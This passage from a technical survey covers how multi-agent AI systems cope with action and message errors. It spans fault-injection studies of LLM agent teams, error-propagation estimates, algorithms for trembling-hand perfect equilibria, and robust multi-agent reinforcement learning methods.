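A message that changes or disappears after an agent has selected it is an action error in the strict sense. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs, using three language models and three team structures on 100 tasks in web use, software engineering and office work. A program intercepted messages at one of three stages: a request for action, an observation returned by a tool, or a handoff of evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision.

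In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their target, and 80.2% of those runs failed. The records of 8,335 failures were complete enough to show whether anything had signalled a problem when the fault occurred. The share of silent failures, meaning those with no such signal, varied greatly between faults.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
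| Altered meaning | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |
| All recorded failures | 20.7% |

A missing message tends to stop the work, while an incomplete one can look normal. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing. The overall failure rate therefore partly reflects this strict standard, which suits tasks where someone has to verify the answer later.

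In runs with faults, "flat" teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. But the flat teams had a second route that sent an untouched copy of the evidence directly to the deciding agent. When the evidence handoff was lost, they did 66.5 percentage points better than sequential teams, while differences at the two earlier stages were below 0.7 points. The result shows the value of a backup copy, and a hierarchical team with the same backup might do just as well.

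Zhou and colleagues also found that switching to the flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs. Switching models rescued at most 4.5%, because even a better model can't use evidence it doesn't receive.

Some teams recovered lost information by requesting it again. In website administration tasks with the DeepSeek model, sequential teams succeeded 72% of the time after losing an observation but never after losing the evidence handoff. The worker was still using its tools when the observation was lost, so it could request the data again. Among 110 runs that lost an observation in sequential and hierarchical teams, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed.

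The effect of each type of fault also depended on the task. In flat teams, altered evidence caused failure in 99.6% of online shopping runs but only 3.1% of software engineering runs. Missing evidence caused failure in 53% of the shopping runs and all of the software runs. A team can therefore be robust to one kind of message error but fail every time another occurs.

### Predicting spread from each agent's response

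Using one value of β for every link hides differences between agents, since a careful analyst may correct an error that a summariser would copy. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measure each agent's response by running the same task with and without a planted error. Another language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance.

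The method uses these scores to estimate how much changes in earlier outputs alter an agent's input, and how much changes in that input alter the agent's output. It then combines the estimates along the team's workflow. Suppose a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that agent passes on half of the change and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, the predicted change in the final answer is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. When several routes lead to the final answer, the method adds their contributions.

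Yu and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models, six team workflows and ten sets of questions. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked all the conditions correctly by susceptibility, even if the predicted sizes were wrong. The measured effect is a change in content, not the probability that the task fails.

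An operator could use such a ranking to decide which agent needs help. Giving retrieved documents to the agent the method identified raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. In the baseline, no agent received documents, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent and how much came from having documents.

### Layers of delegation

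Adding layers to a team can block correct information as well as errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models a team as a tree in which the lowest agents discover facts and each agent above them summarises what it receives. In this model, the loss from crowding many facts together is the same however many layers the tree has, but each additional layer adds a further loss.

He estimates this further loss from records of real research agents. When a search returned a single result, the agent's next turn used it 57.1% of the time. In 1,012 annotated records of multi-agent runs, about one instruction in 16 misdirected the receiving agent. These figures imply that a two-layer team delivers 53.6% as many facts to the top as a single agent does, and a three-layer team delivers 28.7% as many.

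These loss estimates are probably too high. Some of the search results that agents ignored may have been irrelevant, and the estimates use search steps only as a stand-in for summaries passed between agents. The rate of misdirected instructions also comes largely from two software frameworks. Even with these estimates, two layers of agents deliver more facts for the same spending on tasks with more than about 400 facts, because a single agent's token use grows faster than the number of facts.

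Layers protect the top agent by reducing how much it reads. With two layers, it reads ten summaries of ten facts each instead of 100 separate facts. If each item independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance that the top agent reads at least one error falls from 63% to about 10%. But this assumes that a summary of ten facts is no more likely to contain an error than a single fact. If the summaries repeat half of the errors in the underlying facts, the chance is 39%, even if the summarising agents add no errors of their own.

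### When more agents or more checks help

Adding agents or checks reduces error only if the agents' errors are largely independent, the checks can detect them, and the team acts on what the checks find.

Suppose 20% of the workers' errors are ones that a checker shares, and it misses all of these but catches 90% of the others. One checker leaves 20% + 8% = 28% of the errors. A second checker with the same blind spot, but otherwise independent, leaves 20.8%, and a third leaves 20.08%. Adding more checkers of this kind removes almost no further errors, while a less accurate checker without the blind spot could remove many of those that remain. Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee that the checker will lack the blind spot, because accurate models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

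Repetition can make an agent more likely to adopt an error. Xie and colleagues estimated a β of 0.37 for fully linked agents, meaning that an agent that reads the error from one other agent adopts it 37% of the time. If four agents repeat the error, under the model, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84%. This increase would be reasonable if the four had reached the same conclusion independently, but if three of them copied the first, the repetition adds no evidence. A record of where each claim came from would let the agent count the four messages as one.

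Checks work best when they use information that the error couldn't have affected, such as the original document or a second tool reading. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, attempts to recover lost evidence worked while the team still had an unaffected route to it, but failed when the same fault affected every route.

Checks can also introduce errors. Kim and colleagues found coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams but 12.4% in hybrid teams, which combined central checks with discussion between agents.

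Detecting an error isn't enough to stop it from spreading. Xie and colleagues built a program that checks each claim in a message and blocks false ones until the sender corrects them. When they planted false claims and let the program check messages but not block them, the final product was free of the planted error in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% without any protection.

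## Computing strategies for games with errors

An experiment can show how agents respond to an error, but not how much better they could have responded. If the game is small enough to write down, an algorithm can find an equilibrium that allows for errors, and the analyst can compare the agents' behavior with it.

### Why ordinary solvers neglect off-path situations

Suppose that in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, agent A can end the game with a payoff of 0 for both. If A makes a mistake instead, agent B can take 5 from A or take nothing. In equilibrium A ends the game, so B's plan for the mistake never affects the payoffs, and a solver may return a strategy in which B takes nothing. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) uses a similar game to show that a Nash equilibrium strategy can gain nothing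 from an opponent's mistake.

The solvers researchers use for large games can also leave play nearly arbitrary in rare situations, even when the overall strategy is very close to equilibrium. These solvers approach an equilibrium gradually, and each situation influences the strategy in proportion to how often the other agent's play leads to it, so a situation that arises once in a million games has almost no influence.

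### Putting a floor under every action

An information set is a group of situations that an agent can't tell apart, such as poker deals that differ only in the opponent's hand, so the agent has to follow the same policy in all of them. With ten information sets and three actions at each, an agent has 3^10 = 59,049 complete plans. That is already awkward for a solver, and the number grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

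The sequence form assigns a weight *r*(*q*) to each sequence *q* of the agent's own actions instead of listing the agent's plans. The weight is the product of those actions' probabilities. If an agent inspects an order with probability 0.2 and then approves it half the time, "inspect" has weight 0.2 and "inspect, approve" has weight 0.1. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at each decision, the weights of the sequences that add one possible action must sum to the weight of the sequence before it. The agent with 59,049 plans needs 31 weights. Expected payoffs are linear in each agent's weights, provided that agents remember what they knew and did.

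Farina and Gatti (2017), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, showed how to add Selten's trembles to this form. For every sequence *q* and next action *a*, they require

*r*(*qa*) ≥ ε × *r*(*q*),

where ε is here the minimum probability of each action. With a minimum of 1%, "inspect, reject" must have a weight of at least 0.002. The constraint is linear, so in a two-player zero-sum game a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem with fast algorithms, can find the equilibrium.

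If the payoffs are not zero-sum, the solver has to find two strategies that are best responses to each other. Every action must either have exactly its minimum weight or be one of the agent's best actions. These either-or conditions form a linear complementarity problem, which Farina and Gatti solve with Lemke's algorithm. The algorithm follows a path of candidate solutions. Each step is quick, but the path may be very long. They prove that the task is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game and probably has no algorithm that is fast in every case.

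The same method works at a fixed error rate, and each action can have its own minimum. Farina and Gatti suggest using it for robots that can't control their movements perfectly. However, the sequences consist of executed actions, so the method assumes that an agent notices its own slips. It also assumes that slips are independent. An analyst can drop both assumptions by adding a chance event after each selected action. These events can make several agents slip together or hide a slip from the agent that made it, but they make the game larger.

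Finding the exact limit as errors vanish is much harder in practice. In *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017) note that the linear programmes need numbers with about *n* log *n* bits of precision, where *n* is the number of sequences. A small poker game with 674 sequences would need roughly 1,900 decimal digits, compared with about 16 in ordinary computer arithmetic. A fixed error rate of 1% doesn't require this precision, but the programme can still become too large to solve.

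### Which equilibria an algorithm can find quickly

The difficulty usually depends more on the type of game than on the assumptions about errors.

| Type of game | Equilibrium | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, zero-sum | Perfect, quasi-perfect or proper | Time grows at most polynomially with the size of the game |
| Two agents, general payoffs | Perfect or proper | As hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (PPAD-complete) |
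| Three or more agents, general payoffs | Proper | As hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game |
| Any number of agents with a mediator | Perfect correlated | Time grows at most polynomially |

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) lists nine equilibrium refinements that fast algorithms can find in such games. One assumes that only the opponent makes errors, so it suits a reliable agent facing an unreliable opponent. The refinement Ganzfried adds makes an error less likely the more it lowers the agent's payoff at a given decision point. If an agent has three actions with clearly different payoffs, and each worse action is 1% as likely as the next better one, the agent plays them about 99%, 0.99% and 0.01% of the time.

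Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* that finding a proper equilibrium of a step-by-step game with general payoffs is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. They also showed that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard, even with two agents, when general linear constraints define the agents' strategies.

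Teams are often easier to handle than other groups because their members' interests are aligned. In a potential game, a single score rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff by changing its policy. Games in which all agents share one payoff are potential games. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that local search can find a perfect equilibrium of a potential game by improving one agent's policy at a time, but the search may take many steps and end at a poor equilibrium. In the joint project, a search that starts with everyone working alone stops immediately because no agent gains by joining on its own.

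Strategies that account for errors are easier to compute when a mediator recommends actions. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) studies a mediator that privately recommends an action whenever an agent reaches a decision, and stops advising an agent that disobeys. Agents may fail to carry out a recommendation by mistake. For any number of agents, an algorithm can quickly find recommendations that every agent has reason to follow. A team of software agents with a central coordinator could use such a scheme. The algorithm does not try to maximize total payoff, which is NP-hard even without errors.

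### Regret minimisation with a floor

For larger games, researchers replace linear programmes with repeated self-play. An agent's regret for an action is how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had always taken that action. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a running total of regret for each action at each information set, and in the next round plays actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy across all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

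Farina and colleagues adapted this method to perturbed games by requiring the agent to play every action with at least a minimum probability. The algorithm computes an unrestricted mixture of actions, scales it down, and adds the minimum probability to each action. With three actions and a minimum of 1%, the agent plays 0.97 times the unrestricted mixture plus 0.01 on each action, so a mixture that puts everything on the first action becomes 98%, 1% and 1%. The algorithm measures regret against the best mixture that meets the minimums. It has the same worst-case guarantee as without minimums, under which reducing the regret to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

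The method also accepts other linear restrictions at an information set, so the chance of a slip can depend on the selected action. Suppose an agent sends an order for 100 crates in 2% of the cases where it selects 10, but always sends 100 when it selects 100. The analyst enters the probabilities of sending 10 and 100 for each selection, (98%, 2%) and (0%, 100%), and the algorithm considers only mixtures of the two. Selten's minimums can't represent this agent, because it never sends 10 by mistake.

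Kroer and colleagues added the same floors on action probabilities to a different family of algorithms, which replace each agent's best response with a smoother one that changes less abruptly. In theory, the method's error is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so reducing the error tenfold takes only ten times as many rounds.

Both teams tested their methods on Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with two rounds of betting. They measured the agent's regret at each information set as if play had reached it, then took the largest value. In a ten-card version, this worst regret was about 100 times higher for solvers without a floor than for the best solvers with one. The floor hardly slowed progress towards equilibrium until the forced errors prevented further improvement.

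Floors of 0.5% to 1% worked best for learning good play in all situations. At 0.1%, the algorithms learned too slowly in rare situations. A situation that takes three slips to reach arises about once in a billion games at that floor, compared with once in a million at 1%. Floors of 5% and 10% forced so many bad actions that regret stayed high. The 0.5% to 1% floors are not, however, the best choice for predicting how a system with 0.1% errors will behave.

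### Reaching an exact perfect equilibrium

A fixed floor leads to an equilibrium of one perturbed game, not to the limit that Selten defined. Averaging is also inconvenient for strategies stored in neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters does not generally average their strategies.

Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*, presented the first iterative algorithm whose final strategy provably approaches an exact perfect equilibrium. The algorithm gradually lowers the floor on action probabilities while following the equilibrium of the changing game. If a game has several equilibria, the path can split or jump, which makes it difficult to follow. The algorithm therefore adds a small reward for randomising, which leaves exactly one equilibrium at each stage.

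The reward must vanish much faster than the floor. If the floor vanishes first, the algorithm can end at a Nash equilibrium that isn't perfect. In tests on two small poker games and Goofspiel, a bidding card game, the algorithm's average off-path regret was orders of magnitude lower than that of standard solvers. But in Goofspiel, an opponent could gain more over the whole game against its strategies than against those of the standard solvers.

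Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, use progress in off-path situations to decide when to lower the floor. Their algorithm usually starts with a floor of 10%. Whenever the largest regret across all information sets falls below a threshold, it lowers both the floor and the threshold. They tested it on several versions of four games, and the table gives the size of the largest version of each.

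| Game | Information sets | Possible endings |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 30 |
| Leduc poker | 780 | 5,500 |
| Goofspiel | 34,952 | 13,824 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 147,420 |

With a fixed floor of 10%, off-path regret fell quickly but the strategies remained easy to exploit. With a floor of 0.1%, regret did not fall in the smaller version of Goofspiel. The adaptive version ended with a floor of 0.1% or less in every game and performed well on both measures. In Liar's Dice, its worst regret fell below 10^−10. However, Ren and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each game, so a new game might need its own tuning. Their proof also assumes that each stage runs indefinitely, which is impossible in practice.

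### Comparing an existing agent with the equilibrium

The same calculations can evaluate an agent designed without game theory. The analyst estimates the agent's action probabilities at each information set, adds the measured errors, and computes how much the agent could gain by changing its policy. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, a single backward pass through the game finds the best alternative. Checking whether strategies form an exact proper equilibrium is much harder. Zhang and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for two agents. It would also be less informative, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't measure how much the agents could lose.

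Suppose a packing agent should send labelled boxes to a shipping agent. By mistake, it sends the right box without a label in 0.1% of rounds and the wrong box without a label in 0.9%. The shipping agent can't tell these cases apart. Shipping a box is worth 10 if it is the right one and 0 if not, and returning it is worth 4 either way. Nine in ten unlabelled boxes are wrong, so shipping one is worth 1 on average. An agent that ships them has an off-path regret of 4 − 1 = 3, but because unlabelled boxes arrive in only 1% of rounds, this policy loses 0.03 per round.

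The analyst should report both numbers. The loss of 0.03 is the policy's effect at the current error rate, and it could easily disappear in the noise of an ordinary test. The regret of 3 is due to a bad response to unlabelled boxes, which would cause larger losses if such boxes became common. The regret also depends on which error is more likely. If the two error rates were swapped, shipping would be worth 9, and the same policy would have no regret.

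Kroer and colleagues calculate regret by letting the agent improve its later actions as well as its immediate one. This matters if recovery takes several steps. Requesting the missing label, for example, may be worthwhile only if the agent then waits for the reply. If the calculation changed only one action at a time, a poor policy could appear optimal.

### Games estimated from simulation

Most AI systems are too large to write down as a game, but an operator may be able to simulate them. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) start with a small game with a few strategies and estimate its payoffs from simulations. They solve this game, use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find a good response to the solution, add that response to the game, and repeat.

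Their solver looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies each agent's beliefs as well as its strategy. At every information set, the agent's policy must be best given its beliefs about what has happened. If the strategies can lead to that information set, the beliefs follow from the probabilities of the possible histories. If the information set is off-path, the algorithm ranks the histories by plausibility and splits the probability equally among the most plausible ones.

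This calculation doesn't use error rates, which is convenient when nobody has measured them but can lead to bad advice. If the solver ranked the packing agent's two mistakes as equally plausible, it would value shipping an unlabelled box at 5 and recommend that over returning the box, which is worth 4. At the measured error rates, shipping is worth only 1.

Konicki and colleagues tested the solver on about 2,000 models estimated from two versions of a modified Goofspiel. After 5,000 rounds, the largest gain from changing a single action at any information set averaged less than 0.01, in games with payoffs of around 10. They also compared it with an ordinary Nash solver for choosing which strategies to add to the model. It generally led to better models in a Goofspiel variant, although each comparison averaged only five trials. In a bargaining game, neither solver was clearly better over 25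 trials. Konicki and colleagues suggest that beliefs mattered less in the bargaining models because agents could usually tell exactly which situation they were in.

In these comparisons, a model was better if agents playing its ordinary Nash equilibrium had less to gain by changing strategy in the full game, so the tests don't measure robustness to errors. An operator could instead solve the estimated model with measured error rates. The simulations would then have to include errors, because the model contains only situations that the simulated strategies reach and has no information about what follows an error that leads anywhere else.

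### When partners don't play the computed equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent at least its equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. At a fixed error rate, this guarantee holds against every opponent whose errors fit the error model. If there are several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one each agent uses. The most useful results therefore concern zero-sum games, but agents that share a warehouse or a software project are rarely in a zero-sum game.

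Outside two-player zero-sum games, the counterfactual regret methods have no general guarantee of approaching a Nash equilibrium. Konicki and colleagues obtained low regret in games that were not zero-sum, but their proof covers only the two-player zero-sum case. Multiple equilibria also become a practical problem. In the joint project, one solver may return the equilibrium in which everyone joins, and another the one in which everyone works alone. Both answers are correct, but an agent that joins while its partners work alone gets nothing.

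Real partners may not play any equilibrium. In the two-agent joint project, joining is part of an equilibrium at an error rate of 1%, but working alone is better if the partner joins only 70% of the time. An analyst who can observe the partners should therefore also compute the best response to their measured behaviour. That response may work badly if the partners change, so its payoff is worth recalculating over the range of behaviour they could plausibly adopt.

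## Training agents to cope with action errors

The solvers described so far need a written or estimated model of the game. An agent can also learn to handle errors by practising in a simulator that sometimes executes a different action from the one the agent selected. These errors change what the agent learns by taking it into situations it would otherwise rarely reach, and by lowering the value of any action that leads to a situation where an error would greatly reduce its reward. Researchers have studied this mostly with small neural networks that control simulated robots and game characters, not with language models.

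### Random and worst-case replacement

Much of this work builds on Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, who added an opponent to the training. In the first version of their method, the opponent's action replaces the agent's own with probability α at each step. If the agent's policy is π and the opponent's is π̄, the executed actions in situation *s* follow the mixed policy

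π_mix(*a* | *s*) = (1 − α) π(*a* | *s*) + α π̄(*a* | *s*).

The agent looks for the policy that earns the most when the opponent chooses the most harmful replacements:

max_π min_π̄ E[Σ_*t* γ^*t* *r*_*t*].

Here *r*_*t* is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The opponent represents bad luck, not a real attacker.

The second version covers slight errors rather than the rare ones covered by the first. It applies to actions that vary continuously, such as the force of a motor. The opponent adds a bounded disturbance to every action, so the executed action is (1 − α)*a* + α*ā*, where *a* is the agent's choice and *ā* is the opponent's. With α = 0.1, a motor that should push with a force of 10 pushes with only 8 if the opponent chooses −10. Tessler and colleagues compare this disturbance to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a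 robot that is heavier than expected, and the first version's replacement of actions to a sudden shove.

Random and worst-case replacement can favour different policies. Suppose a delivery robot first chooses between a bridge and a road, and then chooses one of five actions on that route. On the bridge, the right action earns 10, three wrong actions cause a short delay and earn 8 each, and the fourth wrong action drops the parcel in the river and earns −20. A wrong action on the bridge earns 1 on average. On the road, the right action earns 9 and every wrong action earns 5. The table shows the expected reward on each route.

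| Route | No errors | Random errors in 10% of actions | Worst-case errors in 10% of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Road | 9 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

At error rates between about 3.8% and 20%, a robot that trains with random errors learns to take the bridge, while one that trains with worst-case errors learns to take the road. Below that range both robots learn to take the bridge, and above it both learn to take the road.

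The example needs two steps because the type of replacement doesn't change which action is best on the bridge itself. It changes how much it is worth to be on the bridge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the general rule for worst-case replacement with probability ρ:

*V*(*s*) = (1 − ρ) max_*a* *Q*(*s*, *a*) + ρ min_*b* *Q*(*s*, *b*).

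*V*(*s*) is the value of situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward from executing action *a* there and continuing under the same rule. For random errors, the average over the wrong actions replaces the minimum.

What the agent learns also depends on whether the training record contains selected or executed actions. Q-learning, a common method, estimates *Q* from experience and assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. If the record contains executed actions, the robot learns that the right action on the bridge earns 10, so it values the bridge at 10 whatever its error rate. It would choose the bridge even if it slipped half the time, because it ignores its own future slips, like an agent in a quasi-perfect equilibrium. If the record contains selected actions, random slips in 10% of actions lower the estimate to the correct 9.1.

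Liu and colleagues also developed a learning algorithm with performance guarantees. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value, and the gap between them limits how far the current policy can be from the best one. For small δ, the number of practice episodes it needs grows roughly in proportion to *SAH*³/δ², where *S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps per episode and δ the tolerated shortfall in reward, so halving δ takes about four times as many episodes. No algorithm can do much better, but the guarantee covers only problems small enough to store in a table. A team of ten agents with five actions each, treated as a single agent, has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible actions.

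### Learning from rare errors in a team

A team can make many different errors, and each one is rare. Suppose ten agents each err in 1% of their actions and have four wrong actions to choose from. A particular wrong action by a particular agent then occurs about once in 400 steps. If that error matters only in situations that arise 1% of the time, it occurs in such a situation about once in 40,000 steps.

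*Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem, in which agents fail completely at random moments. The training data contained many similar steps from before a failure, while the steps after a failure varied widely. The method therefore replays steps more often if the networks still handle them badly. It also uses attention, which lets a network give some inputs more weight than others, to reduce the weight of a failed agent's observations.

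These remedies are harder to apply to small slips. Shi and colleagues mark the inputs from a failed agent with a special value, but an agent that has just slipped usually looks like any other. Replaying errors frequently can also make them seem more common than they are. If steps with an error appear ten times as often as they should, a 1% error rate looks like about 9%, unless the learning rule gives those steps less weight.

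### Whether robustness carries over

In the 82,620 experiments on cooperative teams, Li and colleagues measured how well robustness to one disturbance predicts robustness to another. They used 18 tasks in which agents control robot hands, drone swarms, traffic or the voltage of a power grid. They trained 34 variants of three learning algorithms, with five random starting points each, and evaluated every team under 27 conditions: one without disturbance, 13 with a disturbance, and 13 in which they measured recovery after a disturbance.

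The two random-error conditions test a large team in very different ways. One replaced each agent's action with probability 0.1, and the other replaced only one agent's action, with probability 0.2. In the largest power-grid task, which has 38 agents, disturbing every agent replaces an average of 3.8 actions per step and leaves only about 2% of steps untouched. Disturbing one agent leaves 80% of steps untouched, and all the errors come from that agent.

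Robustness carried over poorly between kinds of disturbance, and between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them. Li and colleagues trained all these teams without deliberate disturbances, so the correlations show only that teams which happen to tolerate one disturbance often don't tolerate another. They don't establish whether training against one disturbance protects against others.

They cite results from two earlier methods as more direct evidence. Teams trained with EIR-MAPPO to withstand wrong actions remained vulnerable to false observations. M3DDPG, which trains every agent against small worst-case changes in the others' actions, produced teams that failed when one agent behaved very differently from normal.

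Ordinary training can also provide some protection. MADDPG, the algorithm most robust to wrong actions, adds random noise to actions throughout training, while the other two algorithms' policies become more predictable as they learn. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's robustness to this exploration noise, which acts as a tremble. The algorithms differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

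Changing only the training settings improved robustness by an average of 35% and performance without disturbance by 53%. Recovery improved the most, by 60%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task using the same measures they report. They also found that sharing a single network among all the agents often reduced robustness, although it helped when the agents had similar roles. This finding is relevant to teams of identical agents.

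In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained teams to win battles on the corridor map of a StarCraft benchmark. They replaced each selected action with a random valid one at a fixed probability (the slip rate), which was the same in training and evaluation. The table compares their own method with MAPPO, a standard algorithm.

| Slip probability per action | Battles won by MAPPO | Battles won by MAGIC |
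|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 5% | 48.3% | 75.8% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 62.3% |
| 20% | 30.5% | 34.2% |

Since the random action sometimes matches the selected one, the error rates are slightly below the slip probabilities. MAGIC gives an agent extra reward for actions that strongly affect its teammates' later situations, provided the team is doing better than expected. More slips made it harder to tell which actions had strong effects. The score for making this distinction (0.5 means guessing) fell from 0.90 without slips to 0.58 at a slip probability of 20%. At that slip probability, the difference between the two methods is well within the variation between training runs.

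The test doesn't show whether training with slips made the teams more robust, because Yu and colleagues evaluated each team only at the slip probability it had trained with. With four probabilities, that covers four of the 16 possible combinations of training and evaluation. Evaluating a team with slips after it had trained without them would show how much training with slips helps. The teams that did train with slips could also be evaluated without them, to measure how much the training lowered their performance when no slips occur.

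### Choosing when faults occur

Training against an opponent that can interfere at every step may make agents too cautious, while random errors may rarely occur at the moments that matter. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first released August 2025) proposes a compromise called MARTA. A team of *N* agents trains with two extra players. At each step, the Switcher either does nothing or picks one agent to malfunction, and the Adversary chooses that agent's action. The Adversary can act randomly or try to do as much harm as possible.

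The agents try to maximise the team's reward. The Switcher tries to minimise it but incurs a penalty *c* for every fault, so it benefits from a fault only if the expected harm is greater than *c*. In the earlier example, the worst action lowers the reward by 30 on the bridge and by 4 on the road, so with *c* = 5 the Switcher would cause faults only on the bridge. As *c* approaches zero, it can benefit from causing faults everywhere, as in ordinary worst-case training.

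The cost limits which faults occur, but not how often they occur. In the game Mguni and colleagues define, the Switcher could make the robot drop its parcel on every crossing. The robot would then learn to avoid the bridge, even if real errors were so rare that the bridge was the better route. Another version of MARTA gives the Switcher a fixed budget of faults, but the designer would still have to choose a budget that reflects the real error rate.

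Mguni and colleagues proved that learning converges to a solution of this game when the values can be stored in a table or computed with a linear formula. They then added MARTA to two neural-network algorithms, QMIX and VDN. The table shows how much MARTA raised the final reward in tests with malfunctioning agents.

| Task | Gain with QMIX | Gain with VDN |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing junctions without collisions | 11.1% | 37.8% |
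| Collecting food together | 44.6% | 3.2% |
| Catching a fleeing opponent | 21.4% | 21.2% |
| StarCraft, three units | 114.9% | 116.7% |
| StarCraft, eight units | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| StarCraft, five units of two types | 24.8% | 20.8% |

Each figure comes from only three training runs. The two largest gains start from very low rewards, and VDN's baseline was 2.57 with a standard deviation of 3.14 between runs. At each step, one agent malfunctioned with a probability between 10% and 60%, depending on the experiment, so the results are better evidence about unreliable agents than about rare slips.

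The timing of the faults mattered. When Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with a random trigger, the team performed much worse at catching an opponent. But selective faults can slow learning. In the junction task, QMIX with MARTA finished with a higher reward than QMIX alone but received less over the whole of training.

### The dispute over worst-case training

Critics argue that worst-case training lowers ordinary performance to protect against unlikely events. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) objects to methods that treat every teammate as a possible adversary, because all of them are unlikely to fail at once. If each of ten agents independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that more than one is faulty is about 0.4%. The objection is weaker when the agents are copies of one model,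 because they may fail together.

Their alternative, EIR, the approach behind EIR-MAPPO, has each agent estimate which teammate is faulty and update the estimate as it observes their actions. Suppose 1% of agents are faulty, and faulty agents take wrong actions 50% of the time while normal agents do so 1% of the time. After one wrong action, the probability that a teammate is faulty rises from 1% to 34%, and after two in a row it reaches 96%. An agent can therefore ignore the first wrong action and change its behaviour after the second. However, if normal agents' errors tend to occur in succession, the second wrong action adds much less evidence.

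EIR assumes that the same agent stays faulty for a whole episode. In tests by Mguni and colleagues, it performed about as well as MARTA when one fixed agent malfunctioned, but worse when the fault could move between agents. This may be partly because of EIR's assumption and partly because the moving faults differed from those in training.

The best evidence for worst-case training comes from Tessler and colleagues, who tested it on simulated robots in MuJoCo. They tuned the settings on a one-legged hopping robot and then used them for other tasks. In most tasks, both versions of their method earned more reward than an ordinary learner, even without disturbances. Although the agents were trained against worst-case actions, they also did well when the tests replaced their actions with random ones, so in these tasks the training carried over to a milder kind of error.

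The opponent also makes the agent explore, so these gains don't show that caution has no downside. Agents trained with replacement beat the ordinary learner even when the researchers added no other exploration noise. When the researchers kept the worst-case learning rule but stopped the opponent from acting during practice, the replacement version lost its advantage. The version with bounded disturbances kept most of its gain, so exploration can't explain all the results. Tessler and colleagues suggest that learning against an opponent also discourages policies that fit the training conditions too closely.

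Some of their results support the critics. In a pole-balancing task, the replacement version did worse than the ordinary learner, possibly because a strong opponent kept knocking the pole over and the agent never learned to balance it. That would be a failure to learn rather than excessive caution, and a weaker opponent might have prevented it. Performance also fell when the opponent received more training updates than the agent, although in theory the order shouldn't matter with replacement. Some of the decline may be because the agent received fewer updates in that experiment.

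Whether worst-case training is worthwhile depends on how much worse the worst action is than an average wrong one, and on how likely the worst one is. With 10% errors, the delivery robot loses 0.5 by taking the road instead of the bridge if its errors are random, and loses 1.6 by taking the bridge instead of the road if they are the worst possible. The road is therefore better only if the designer thinks there is at least a 24% chance of the worst possible errors. If the designer has measured the errors, training with the measured distribution is the better default. Worst-case training makes most sense for the few actions that could do irreversible harm.

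### New partners with different errors

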